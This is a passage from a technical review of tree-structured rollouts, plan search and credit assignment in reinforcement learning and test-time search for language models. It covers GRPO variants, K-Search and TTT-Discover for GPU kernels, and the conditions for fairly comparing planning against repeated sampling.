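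The choice of branch point also mattered. With half the answers starting afresh and a length penalty included, Qwen3-8B scored 55.8% with branch points chosen by semantic entropy, 49.3% with token entropy and 49.0% with random branch points. The size of these differences is uncertain because the team reports each method's best score on each test set during training. Two of the four benchmarks also have only 30 problems each, so solving one more problem raises the score on either by 3.3 points.

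### Credit from sibling branches

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so it penalizes a good choice of algorithm when a later typing error makes the rollout fail. A tree allows a separate estimate of credit for each step. The value V of a partial answer is the share of its leaves that pass, and the credit for a step is the change in V from one branch point to the next.

Suppose the tree splits into two branches after the header of the duplicate-finding function, and the policy completes each branch four times. Three of the programs that begin with `seen` pass, but only one that begins with `for` does. The value at the header is 4/8 = 0.5. Choosing `seen` raises it to 0.75, for a credit of +0.25, while choosing `for` lowers it to 0.25, for a credit of −0.25. The failed program that begins with `seen` now affects the credit for that choice only by lowering the average.

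ROSE uses this difference, with a penalty for correct answers that are longer than necessary. TreeRL adds a comparison with the average of all leaves for the problem, V_root, and reduces the credit for steps that many answers share:

credit = [(V − V_root) + (V − V_parent)] / √n

Here n is the number of leaves below the step. If 40% of all leaves pass, the credit for `seen` is (0.35 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.30. In TreeRL's experiments, leaving out the comparison with the parent lowered the average score by 1.3 points, and leaving out the division by √n lowered it by 1.9.

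Two studies measure the benefit of the tree separately from the benefit of finer credit assignment. On questions that need several searches, Tree-GRPO scored 33.8% when it used its tree only to produce more answers, compared with 31.8% for independent sampling with the same amount of compute. Adding comparisons within each tree raised the score to 36.8%. With Qwen3-8B, pass@8 was 49.6% for GRPO without a tree, 52.3% for ROSE with GRPO's ordinary advantages, and 55.8% for ROSE with its own credit rule.

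Comparing answers within a tree requires enough branches. When Ji and colleagues relied only on these comparisons, training collapsed with three answers per tree but not with seven. A tree provides no useful comparison when all its answers get the same reward. If each answer independently had a 20% chance of success, this would happen 52% of the time with three answers and 21% of the time with seven. Answers from the same tree are more alike than independent ones, so identical rewards are even more common in practice.

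### Branching after the reasoning section

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO*, analyse a simple tree in which the model writes K reasoning sections and then M answers after each. The value of a reasoning section is the average reward of its answers. They ask how much the advantage of a given section varies by chance, depending on which answers the model happens to write. As K grows, their estimate of this variance approaches

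σ² / (M · s²)

where σ² is the variance of the reward among answers that follow this section, and s² is the variance of the true success rates across sections. Sampling more reasoning sections cannot bring the variance below this level, but writing more answers after each section can. If a section has only one answer, that answer's pass or failure is the only direct evidence of its quality, however many other sections there are.

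The formula is accurate only when M is large. Suppose a section leads to a correct answer half the time, and success rates across sections average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The formula gives a variance of 4 with one answer per section and 1 with four. With a very large number of sections, the exact values are 1 and 0.57, because GRPO divides by a standard deviation that also includes the sampling noise. Four answers therefore reduce the variance by about 43% in this example, compared with 75% under the formula. Sampling more sections also averages out noise in the update as a whole, a benefit this analysis doesn't include.

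The experiments used a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to compare branching, with four reasoning sections and four answers for each, against sixteen sections with one answer each. After training on code, the results were about equal. Branching scored 58.7% on HumanEval, against 57.8% without it, and its pass@32 on LiveBench's coding problems was 14.7%, against 14.1%. However, a training step took 93 seconds with branching and 187 seconds without. The gains in mathematics were larger, with branching scoring 70.6% on GSM8K, against 65.1% without it.

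For code, this kind of branching mainly reduces the compute needed per sample and improves credit assignment. It does less to vary the strategies tried, because the four programs that follow one reasoning section will usually share its strategy.

### When the model repeats its proposals

A tree search can explore only the continuations that the model proposes. Li and Tao measured how varied these were when Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted crosswords. Although their software raised the temperature from 0.8 to 1.2 whenever the model repeated itself, 81% of the proposals in 127 calls were duplicates, and the search visited only 16 different states. The search failed even when the software scored each step using the true answers, so Li and Tao conclude that the lack of variety in the proposals limited it, rather than the quality of the scores.

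Tree search worked much better on BlocksWorld, a block-stacking puzzle, where it raised the success rate from 26.7% to 66.7% at about 15 times the cost. Each position in BlocksWorld has a short list of legal moves, so the software could replace a repeated proposal with a move the model had not tried. No such list exists for the next step of a program.

The evidence on duplicates comes from a single environment with 30 puzzles, and the failure was only partial. Tree search completed none of the crosswords, while the ordinary agent completed two, but it raised the average share of correct clues from 10.3% to 22.7%. Lack of variety isn't always the limiting factor, either. In a small test on database queries, Li and Tao blamed the model that scored the steps.

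The same problem should be worse after entropy collapse. If a policy gives `seen` a probability of 0.97, four continuations sampled there will all begin with `seen` 89% of the time. LATR would not branch there, because no other token reaches its threshold of 0.25. Trees can make better use of the variety a policy still has, but they can't restore strategies the policy has almost stopped using.

### OPTS-TTPO

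*OPTS-TTPO* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) addresses two remaining problems: how to weight the branches during training and where to place them.

If three continuations branch from the same point, a tree stores their shared beginning once and each ending separately. An update that counts every stored token equally therefore gives the endings too much weight. TTPO, the training half of the method, divides the weight of each branch point equally among its continuations, so each of the three endings counts for a third. The team proves that this gives the same update on average as independent sampling, provided that the decision to branch doesn't depend on what follows the branch point. They checked this with Qwen3-1.7B by comparing weighted and unweighted updates with a reference update from independent samples. As they added up to 15 branches, the relative error of the unweighted update grew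 from 0.13 to 0.49, while that of the weighted update stayed near 0.13.

OPTS, the search half, branches at the point where the result fell furthest below the predicted chance of success. A second network, called a critic, estimates that chance for each partial answer. If the critic gives a partial answer a 60% chance and the full answer fails, the shortfall is 0.6, so that position is a good place to try again. When a mistake ruins a promising answer, the search therefore tends to return to a point before the mistake.

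This choice depends on what followed the branch point, so it breaks the condition for an unbiased update. Lu and colleagues derive a limit on the resulting bias and accept some of it to find more correct answers. With eight rollouts per problem, OPTS found a correct answer to 75.6% of 902 mathematics problems, compared with 73.0% for independent sampling. With 128 rollouts, the figures were 82.6% and 80.8%. The search used the checker's result for each answer to decide where to branch next, which is possible during training but not for a user who cannot check answers.

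Policies trained with OPTS-TTPO also did better than PPO policies under ordinary sampling. Across four Qwen3 models trained with the same number of rollouts, pass@32 was 0.4 to 2.3 points higher and average accuracy 0.7 to 2.3 points higher. All these language-model tests used mathematics.

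## Does plan search help when programs are scored rather than passed or failed?

Some programs receive a score instead of a pass or a fail. For example, a GPU kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor, is scored on its speed once it gives correct results. Engineers keep only the fastest kernel from a long search, so the quality of the average attempt hardly matters.

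Suppose policy A always writes a kernel 1.5 times as fast as the reference, while policy B matches the reference's speed 99% of the time and is three times as fast in the other 1%. Training on mean reward would favour A, because B's average speed is only 1.02 times the reference. But 100 attempts from B have a 63% chance of including at least one kernel that is three times as fast.

A program's score also depends on both the idea and the code, so a bug can make a good idea look bad. *Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a search for a fast lasso regression solver. Two programs followed the same suggestion to align certain arrays with the processor's cache. One failed to compile because of a missing type conversion and scored zero, while the other raised the score from 0.202 to 0.226. If a sound idea produces a working program 30% of the time, one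 attempt will fail 70% of the time, but seven attempts will all fail only 8% of the time.

### K-Search

*K-Search* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, gives each idea several attempts. It keeps a tree of optimisation ideas in ordinary language, each attached to the program it would modify. The search works as follows:

1. A language model proposes a few initial ideas and gives each a priority between 0 and 1.
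2. The software picks the untried idea with the highest priority.
3. The model writes a kernel that uses the idea, and the software compiles it, checks its output and times it. This repeats until seven attempts in a row bring no improvement.
4. The software attaches the best of these kernels to the idea.
5. The model reads the result and edits the tree. It can add ideas, change priorities or delete branches.
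6. The search returns to step 2 until it has used 120 evaluations.

The model's weights never change, so it learns only from the results in its prompt. Unlike PlanSearch, K-Search uses those results to decide which ideas to try next. It uses at least seven evaluations per idea, so a budget of 120 evaluations covers at most 17 ideas.

In one run on an attention kernel, the model started with three ideas and gave the highest priority to processing several attention heads together. That worked, so it lowered the priority of processing each head separately and later deleted that idea. At evaluation 42 it also deleted the third idea (splitting a long sequence among processor blocks), but added a version with less overhead to the successful kernel. The best kernel appeared at evaluation 102. A search that tested sequence-splitting only on its own would have missed this combination.

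### The 14.3-fold gain and the average

Cao and colleagues compared K-Search with OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, two evolutionary systems that keep an archive of programs and use a model to modify the better ones. All three used Gemini 3 Pro and 120 evaluations, with three runs per kernel. A score of 100 means a kernel is as fast as the one in FlashInfer, a library that experts tuned by hand.

| Kernel | K-Search | OpenEvolve | ShinkaEvolve |
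|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts layer | 44.1 | 3.1 | 27.9 |
| MLA attention, reading a prompt | 57.4 | 19.5 | 11.3 |
| GQA attention, generating text | 76.0 | 44.2 | 27.7 |
| MLA attention, generating text | 47.1 | 39.9 | 34.7 |
| Average | 56.1 | 26.7 | 25.4 |

K-Search's 14.3-fold gain over OpenEvolve comes from the first row, where OpenEvolve barely produced a usable kernel. On the same kernel, its gain over ShinkaEvolve is 1.58-fold. K-Search's average score is 2.10 times OpenEvolve's, or 1.74 times if the mixture-of-experts layer is excluded. Its kernels rarely beat FlashInfer's. Its GQA kernel was slower than those from the evolutionary systems on 20 workloads with small batches, where splitting the sequence took more time than it saved.

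The gains can be much smaller across a broad set of problems. Poddar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) ran *KernelOPT*, which also writes plans before code, on all 250 problems of the KernelBench benchmark. The average speedup over PyTorch's own compiler was 1.40-fold for single operations, 1.15-fold for combinations of operations and 1.07-fold for whole models. The study has no version without plans, so it can't show how much the plans contributed.

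### Valuing a program by its best offspring

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) build the preference for the best result into both search and training. Their method, TTT-Discover, works on one problem at a time. Each node of its tree is a complete program, unlike in the tree rollouts used for ordinary training, which branch from partial answers. The software picks a program, the model writes 64 new versions of it, and the best two join the archive. To pick a program s, the software computes

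score(s) = Q(s) + c · R · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

Q(s) is the value of program s. The second term is an exploration bonus, where c is a constant, R is the range of rewards in the archive, and P(s) is larger for higher-ranked programs. T is the total number of expansions so far, and n(s) is the number of expansions of s and its descendants.

Tree searches traditionally set the value to the mean result of the attempts below a node. TTT-Discover uses the maximum. Suppose the model has written four new versions of each of two kernels, with these speeds relative to a reference (0 means that the kernel failed):

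| Parent | New versions | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4, 1.4, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.45 | 1.5 |
| B | 0, 0, 0.8, 2.4 | 0.80 | 2.4 |

A is the better place to continue if we use the mean, and B is better if we use the maximum. The version with speed 2.4, which we call C, also joins the archive. C has not been expanded, so its value is its own speed. It ranks above B and has fewer visits, so the software tries C first. If the best new version made from C reaches only 1.9, C's value falls to 1.9, and the search may return to B. If C produces a kernel with speed 3.0, C's value rises to 3.0 but B's stays at 2.4, because scores pass up only one generation.

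Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPU Forecasters*, use the same search without training the model. They describe the search as backing up the best descendant's score, but their version also updates only the direct parent.

TTT-Discover trains the model during the search. Its objective gives extra weight to the best attempts, like the rules that favour rare successes. Each program counts in proportion to exp(β · r), where r is its reward. With β = 2, a program with reward 2 counts e² ≈ 7.4 times as much as one with reward 1. The trainer adjusts β for each group of programs to keep a few outliers from dominating the update.

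Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed parts of the method on TriMul, a kernel from the protein-structure model AlphaFold 3. Every version made 25,600 attempts with the same open model, gpt-oss-120b:

| Training | Choice of starting program | Best time (µs) |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the best | Tree search | 1,203 |
| Favours the best | Usually the best so far, sometimes random | 1,329 |
| Mean reward | Tree search | 1,986 |
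| None | Tree search | 2,061 |
| Favours the best | Always from scratch | 5,274 |
| Mean reward | Always from scratch | 5,329 |
| None | Always from scratch | 5,352 |

Building on earlier programs made by far the largest difference. Training on mean reward added little, while training that favoured the best attempts cut the time by another 40%. The experiment did not test the maximum against the mean as a measure of a program's value, and a much cruder way of choosing programs came within about 10% of the full method. Each result also comes from a single run.

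On the official leaderboard, TTT-Discover's TriMul kernel took 1,161 µs, against 1,371 µs for the best human entry. On a second task, an attention kernel for AMD hardware, TTT-Discover did not beat the best human kernel. Independent sampling was weak on TriMul but did well on a combinatorics problem posed by Paul Erdős, where the aim is to lower an upper bound. The best of 25,600 independent attempts gave 0.380906, improving on the previous record of 0.380924. TTT-Discover did better still, with 0.380876.

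TTT-Discover's model reasons before it writes code, but the method does not use separate plans. Its results support searching for the maximum score and reusing good programs, whatever form the ideas take.

### Research ideas as plans

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) directly compares search and reinforcement learning on plans. A model proposes a research idea in ordinary language, a language model turns it into code changes, and software runs the experiment. One task was to improve GRPO training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, scored by validation accuracy. The other was to improve the pretraining of a small language model, scored by 1 divided by its validation loss after 25 minutes. An idea whose code failed scored zero.

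The evolutionary search ran for ten rounds with 50 or 80 ideas in each. In every round after the first, the model combined and varied ideas that had beaten the baseline, and proposed new ones that differed from a sample of earlier ideas. Variations gradually replaced new proposals. The best idea for mathematics training reached 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for the baseline and 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. In pretraining, the best idea cut the time to a target loss from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, though the human record was 2.1 minutes.

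With GPT-5 on the pretraining task, the search clearly beat independent sampling of the same number of ideas, up to 240. But only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving over the ten rounds, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early. Sonnet found the 69.4% result by the third batch. It dropped GRPO's clipping and then tuned settings, which is closer to refining one good idea than to exploring many.

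Si and colleagues used reinforcement learning (GRPO) to train Qwen3-30B, with groups of 256 ideas for the mathematics training task and 128 for the pretraining task. Average accuracy on the mathematics task rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 updates, and average reward on the pretraining task rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 updates. The best score in each batch fluctuated without an upward trend.

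Much of the rise in the average may come from ideas that were easier to code. In pretraining, an idea that matches the baseline scores about 0.31. If every working idea scored that, the increase in the share of working ideas from 63% to 80% would raise the average from 0.194 to 0.246 without any idea getting better.

The model's behaviour fits this explanation. Its reasoning before each idea quickly became shorter, and early in training the ideas that followed long reasoning had failed more often. Its ideas also became much less varied, so moving from code to plans does not prevent the narrowing. On the pretraining task, two simple ideas, swapping one normalisation method for another and averaging the weights of successive checkpoints, made up 51 of 128 proposals at the start and 119 of 128 at the end.

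The team tried three repairs, all on the mathematics task:

- They added ideas and results from the previous round to the prompt, which brought no significant improvement.
- They rewarded longer output, with the bonus capped at 0.3. The reasoning stopped shrinking, but the total reward did not rise.
- They penalised ideas that shared many words with those of the previous round. Similarity stayed steady, but scores were not markedly better than in the main run.

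The team stopped these runs early, so a benefit might have appeared later. The third repair also measured wording, which is a poor guide to strategy. All three repairs left GRPO optimizing average reward, and the team did not try an objective like TTT-Discover's.

The comparison between search and reinforcement learning is uneven because the search used stronger models and, unlike the main reinforcement learning runs, showed them earlier results. But the search got its better results with fewer experiments, testing 500 or 800 ideas per model, while reinforcement learning tested roughly 10,000 and 8,700.

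### Plans, feedback or computation?

K-Search differs from the evolutionary systems in that it writes plans, debugs each one repeatedly and keeps a record of what worked. Cao and colleagues did not remove these parts one at a time. They also gave each system the same number of evaluations but did not match the amount of text the model generated, and K-Search uses extra model calls to maintain its tree.

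Comparing searches by the number of programs they test makes sense when testing is the bottleneck. Khan and colleagues needed an average of 20 seconds to test a kernel written in the Triton language and 153 seconds for one written in CUDA. But their experiments also show that extra model computation can help without plans. One search proposed four times as many kernels as another, used a trained model to predict their speed and tested only the most promising quarter. With the same number of tests, it found faster kernels on three of six tasks, equally fast ones on one and slower ones on two.

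*AVO* (2026) controls for computation by matching running time on the same hardware. Its agent, which plans, tests and debugs, beat the strongest of three evolutionary systems by about 31%, but it also had tools and a lasting memory, so planning may not be the reason for the gain. *ELMER* (2026) uses a cleaner control that changes only the form of the proposals. It trains two versions of a model on the same examples with the same objective, one to propose changes in ordinary language and the other in code.

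For kernels, the closest test is the method of Jiang and colleagues, Guidance-TTT. It keeps TTT-Discover's tree search and its objective but splits the work between two models. Qwen3-8B proposes a change in words, and the much stronger GLM-5.2 writes the program. Only the small model trains. The team tested variants on TriMul and on a packing problem scored from 0 to 100:

| Variant | Packing score | TriMul time (µs) |
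|---|---|---|
| Trained planner | 91.9 | 1,226 |
| Untrained planner | 84.9 | 1,257 |
| Trained planner, shown a second program's summary | 82.1 | 1,167 |
| Qwen3-8B trained to write whole programs | 41.6 | 9,665 |

The first two rows isolate the effect of training the planner, which helped on both tasks. The size of the effect is uncertain because each row is a single run, and adding a second summary to the prompt changed both results by more than training did. The last row can't show that plans are better than code, because it also replaces GLM-5.2 with a far weaker programmer. CORAL, a system of untrained agents that share a memory, used GLM-5.2 and scored 83.8 on packing, close to the untrained planner, and 1,180 µs on TriMul, better than the untrained planner.

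A fairer comparison uses gpt-oss-120b as the programmer in both cases. Training only the small planner gave a packing score of 83.2, and training the large model with TTT-Discover gave 83.7. Training the planner took 3,840 attempts instead of 25,600 and cost about $120 instead of $283. On this evidence, training a planner saves money but doesn't find better programs.

Guidance-TTT's search also narrowed, even though its objective favours the best result. The best packing program appeared in round 27, and none of the 341 working programs from the last three rounds was better. Every program the software chose to modify in those rounds descended from a single ancestor. The lasso search got stuck in the same way for seven rounds, then found a better solver in the eighth.

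## When does planning gain nothing over repeated sampling?

Writing a plan uses tokens that could instead go to more attempts without one. Planning gains nothing when those extra attempts would have solved just as many problems. Many published comparisons do not test this, because they give each method the same number of attempts regardless of how many tokens an attempt uses.

### Conditions for a fair test

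Planning and repeated sampling should be compared at the same budget in tokens or money. That budget should include plans, criticism, code, the prompts the model processes again at each step, and any judge that picks the answer. For example, each PlanSearch program took almost six times as many generated tokens as a program generated directly.

The baseline should also have the same tools, hints and test output as the planning model, and it should be allowed to reason before it writes code if the planning model is. Otherwise the gain may come from the reasoning or the feedback rather than from the planning.

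Each method needs its own temperature, chosen for the number of attempts and tuned on problems outside the test set. The best temperature for Codex rose with the number of samples, and a baseline that stays at a low temperature will produce more repeated samples than necessary.

The test also needs several seeds, because an agent's results vary between runs. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) ran the programming agent SWE-agent on 497 GitHub issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. When they repeated one setup three times, between 19% and 42% of the issues changed outcome, depending on the model. After they moved one step of the agent's plan, DeepSeek-V3 solved 196 issues instead of 191, but its success rate on the issues with stable outcomes fell from 38.3% to 38.0%.

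### When a plan triples the cost

Suppose writing a plan makes each attempt three times as expensive. Ten planned attempts then cost as much as 30 plain ones, so planning has to beat 20 extra samples. If a plain attempt passes with probability p, and attempts are independent, a planned attempt breaks even when its own chance of passing is

q = 1 − (1 − p)³

| Plain attempt passes | Planned attempt must pass |
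|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 20% | 49% |
| 50% | 88% |

If each plain attempt has a p = 5% chance of success, ten attempts include a success 40% of the time, and 30 do so 79% of the time. If ten attempts with planning used as much compute as 30 plain ones and included a success 70% of the time, planning would be 30 points better at equal attempts but 9 points worse at equal compute.

Planning can still do much better than repeated sampling on problems where plain samples keep repeating a wrong strategy. Suppose only one strategy works, and the policy uses it in one plain program out of 1,000. Thirty plain attempts have a 3% chance of finding it. If one plan in ten uses that strategy and the code follows the plan, ten planned attempts have a 65% chance. A benchmark mixes such problems with ones that plain sampling can solve given a larger budget, so the average result depends heavily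 on how many there are of the second kind.

### Picking the right answer

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k answers is correct, but a user usually needs one answer. If that answer is picked at random, its chance of being correct is the average success rate of the pool. PlanSearch often lowered that average while raising pass@200, so without a good way to check answers, it could leave the user worse off than repeated sampling.

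Majority voting is a poor check for this purpose, because planning is meant to help when the most common answer is wrong. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 samples per problem on two mathematics benchmarks and found many problems whose correct solutions appeared only rarely, so a vote tends to discard them.

Tests are a better check for programs, but weak tests let some wrong ones through. Suppose an attempt is correct with probability c, and wrong but still able to pass the tests with probability f. If a user keeps sampling until a program passes, that program is correct with probability

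c / (c + f)

More attempts make it likelier that something passes, but they don't change this ratio.

Across a mix of problems, the share of wrong programs among those that pass grows with the number of attempts. Suppose half the problems are easy (c = 0.5, f = 0.01) and half are hard (c = 0.01, f = 0.03), and the user takes the first program that passes:

| Attempts allowed | User gets a correct program | User gets a wrong program | Difference (points) |
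|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 2% | 24 |
| 5 | 50% | 8% | 42 |
| 100 | 61% | 38% | 23 |

Easy problems get a passing program within a few attempts, so nearly all later passes come from hard problems, where three out of four passing programs are wrong. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, five attempts are better than 100, even if the extra attempts took no compute.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real programs. They accepted programs that passed the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP, then checked them against the much larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests used only whole numbers. The share of wrong programs rose with the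 number of attempts, steeply for Llama-3.1-70B and more gradually for the Code Llama models. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that analysis.

Weaker models also wrote more of these wrong but passing programs. Some of these models could not match a single answer from GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. The models date from 2024 or earlier and the problems are easy by current standards, but the ratio c / (c + f) limits any model whose tests miss errors.

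Plans can change that ratio, unlike extra samples from the same policy. A plan that leads to the right algorithm raises c, while one that leads to a plausible but wrong algorithm may raise f. A fair comparison should therefore select a program using the tests a user would have, then score it on a stricter set.

### Plan search against repeated agent runs

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera et al., September 2026) compares plan search with repeated runs of a plain agent, which chooses one action at a time without a written plan. In plan search, the model writes up to four competing plans, and the agent carries out each one from a fresh start. A judge then scores a summary of each run against a rubric based on the task description, without seeing the true outcome, and picks the best run. The control runs the plain agent three times, and the same judge picks the best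 run in the same way.

The agents could take at most 24 steps in the environment and used the model developers' recommended temperature of 1.0, without further tuning. These are the success rates, averaged over three seeds. ALFWorld is the simulated household described earlier, and Mind2Web and WebArena test agents on websites.

| Benchmark | Model | One plain run | Three plain runs, judge picks | Any of three plain runs succeeds | Plan search, judge picks |
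|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4% | 41.0% | 51.3% | 40.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9% | 30.4% | 38.1% | 29.6% |
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0% | 52.6% | 60.0% | 91.8% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6-35B | 53.5% | 66.4% | 75.8% | 79.6% |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 45.5% | 45.2% | 59.4% | 58.0% |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6-35B | 33.2% | 38.6% | 54.8% | 57.7% |
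| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 5.8% | 5.9% | 7.7% | 5.7% |
| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6-35B | 4.2% | 4.4% | 6.9% | 5.2% |

On SWE-bench, the only programming benchmark of the four, repeated plain runs scored slightly higher than plan search with both models. The gaps of 1.0 and 0.8 points are smaller than the variation between seeds, so the result is best read as a tie. But plan search averaged more runs per issue (3.26 with DeepSeek-V4 and 3.76 with Qwen3.6-35B, against three for the control) and generally used more tokens. With equal compute, the plain agent would probably have done better relative to plan search.

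Plan search was far ahead on ALFWorld and WebArena. On ALFWorld it beat even a perfect choice among the three plain runs, so its lead can't be due to the judge's choices and the plans must have led to better runs. Oota and colleagues matched the number of runs only roughly and did not match tokens, so the lead at equal compute is uncertain, though a few more plain runs would probably not close the 39-point gap found with DeepSeek-V4.

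The judge missed many successful runs. For 51.3% of SWE-bench issues, at least one of DeepSeek-V4's three plain runs produced a fix, but the judge's choices fixed only 41.0%. On WebArena, the same model did no better with three runs and the judge than with one run. Better selection among plain runs could gain up to ten points on SWE-bench, where plan search gained nothing. The table doesn't report how often plan search produced at least one correct candidate, so the judge may have missed correct patches there too.

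Hierarchical planning did better on SWE-bench. An agent that splits the task into subgoals and hands them to separate workers fixed 44.2% of the issues with DeepSeek-V4 and 33.0% with Qwen3.6-35B, without choosing among several runs, though it used more tokens than the plain agent. The tie is therefore evidence only against searching over competing plans.

Trying different forms of planning added little to repeating the best one, hierarchical planning. With DeepSeek-V4, three hierarchical runs together fixed 53.8% of the issues, counting an issue as fixed if any run fixed it. Four runs, each with a different planning method and one of them using plan search, together fixed 55.2%. With Qwen3.6-35B, the three hierarchical runs fixed 44.9% and the four different methods fixed 44.5%.

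### Did the agents follow their plans?

Oota and colleagues also gave the plain agent a written plan and used a rule-based program to check whether the agent carried out every checkable step in order, allowing extra actions in between. On SWE-bench, only 12% to 25% of runs kept to the plan, depending on the model. On ALFWorld, the share fell from 37–50% for plans of four or five steps to 5–21% for plans of six or seven.

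These percentages are rough. Two people who judged 100 ALFWorld runs agreed on 71% of them, a chance-corrected agreement of 0.35. The program's judgments matched each person's about as well as the two people's matched each other.

Giving the plain agent a written plan had little consistent effect on its results. On SWE-bench, its success rate went from 38.4% to 36.0% with DeepSeek-V4, from 17.9% to 22.3% with Qwen3.6-35B, and from 12.7% to 12.6% with Gemma-4-26B.

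Plan adherence is the share of planned steps that the agent completes within its budget. The hierarchical agent completed only 16% of its planned steps on SWE-bench with DeepSeek-V4 and 27% with Qwen3.6-35B, yet it had the highest success rate. These adherence figures come from a single seed. Plan search's scores of 93% and 78% aren't comparable because they count whole candidate plans instead of steps. Low adherence doesn't by itself make a plan useless, because an agent may need only the first part or may have good reason to depart from the rest.

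### When a reasoning model makes the proposals

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, studied a search over scientific hypotheses. Their system proposes a hypothesis about a dataset, writes and runs code to test it, and earns a reward if the result reverses the model's belief about whether the hypothesis is true. Each new hypothesis builds on earlier ones in a tree. To choose where to continue, the software computes

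score = average reward in the branch + C · √(2 · ln(visits to parent) / visits to branch)

The second term is an exploration bonus, as in TTT-Discover. Greedy search sets C to 0, so it always follows the branch with the best average.

With GPT-4o, the full tree search found more surprising results than greedy search and the other baselines, and it did best on 17 of 21 datasets. When the reasoning model o4-mini proposed the hypotheses, tree search and greedy search performed similarly over 500 hypotheses. Agarwal and colleagues conjecture that reasoning models propose fewer duplicates, which makes a bonus for unexplored branches less necessary. They also expect greedy search to fall behind with a larger budget.

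With o4-mini, both methods still beat independent sampling, so the result suggests that a better proposer can make one part of a search unnecessary while the rest still helps. The reward depends on the model's own beliefs, so the finding may not carry over to programs scored by tests.

### Likely causes

Planning can't outperform repeated sampling if the plan doesn't affect the code, because each attempt then uses more compute without being any more likely to succeed. In the earlier example with p = 5%, tripling the compute per attempt would cut the chance of success from 79% to 40%, since the same total compute would cover a third as many attempts. A simple check is to give the model a plan from a different attempt at the same problem. If the mix of strategies in the code stays the same, the plans aren't affecting it.

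A plan may also tell the model to do what it would have done anyway. Liu and colleagues removed the standard instructions to find the bug, reproduce it, patch it and test the patch. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small still followed much of this routine and lost only a little accuracy, while the DeepSeek models lost more. The instructions describe a general routine rather than a strategy for one problem, but a plan that names the model's usual algorithm should likewise add little. In some cases the instructions did harm because the model wrote a faulty test to reproduce the bug and then kept trying to satisfy it. Without the instructions, it skipped the test and fixed the issue.

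Plans that differ only in wording also waste attempts. Ten plans that contain only three strategies give only three chances of finding the right one. Repeated proposals also hampered tree search in the LiTS crosswords. Counting the strategies in the finished programs would reveal repetition that a count of different plans would miss.

A reasoning model may already try several approaches before it writes any code, so a separate plan would repeat that work. This would fit the o4-mini result and o1-mini's gain of only half a point from PlanSearch, though neither experiment tested this explanation directly. Long reasoning doesn't guarantee variety, however, since a model can consider several approaches in every attempt and still settle on the same one each time. A very small model may be unable to carry out a good plan, which could be why SGE barely helped the 600-million-parameter model.
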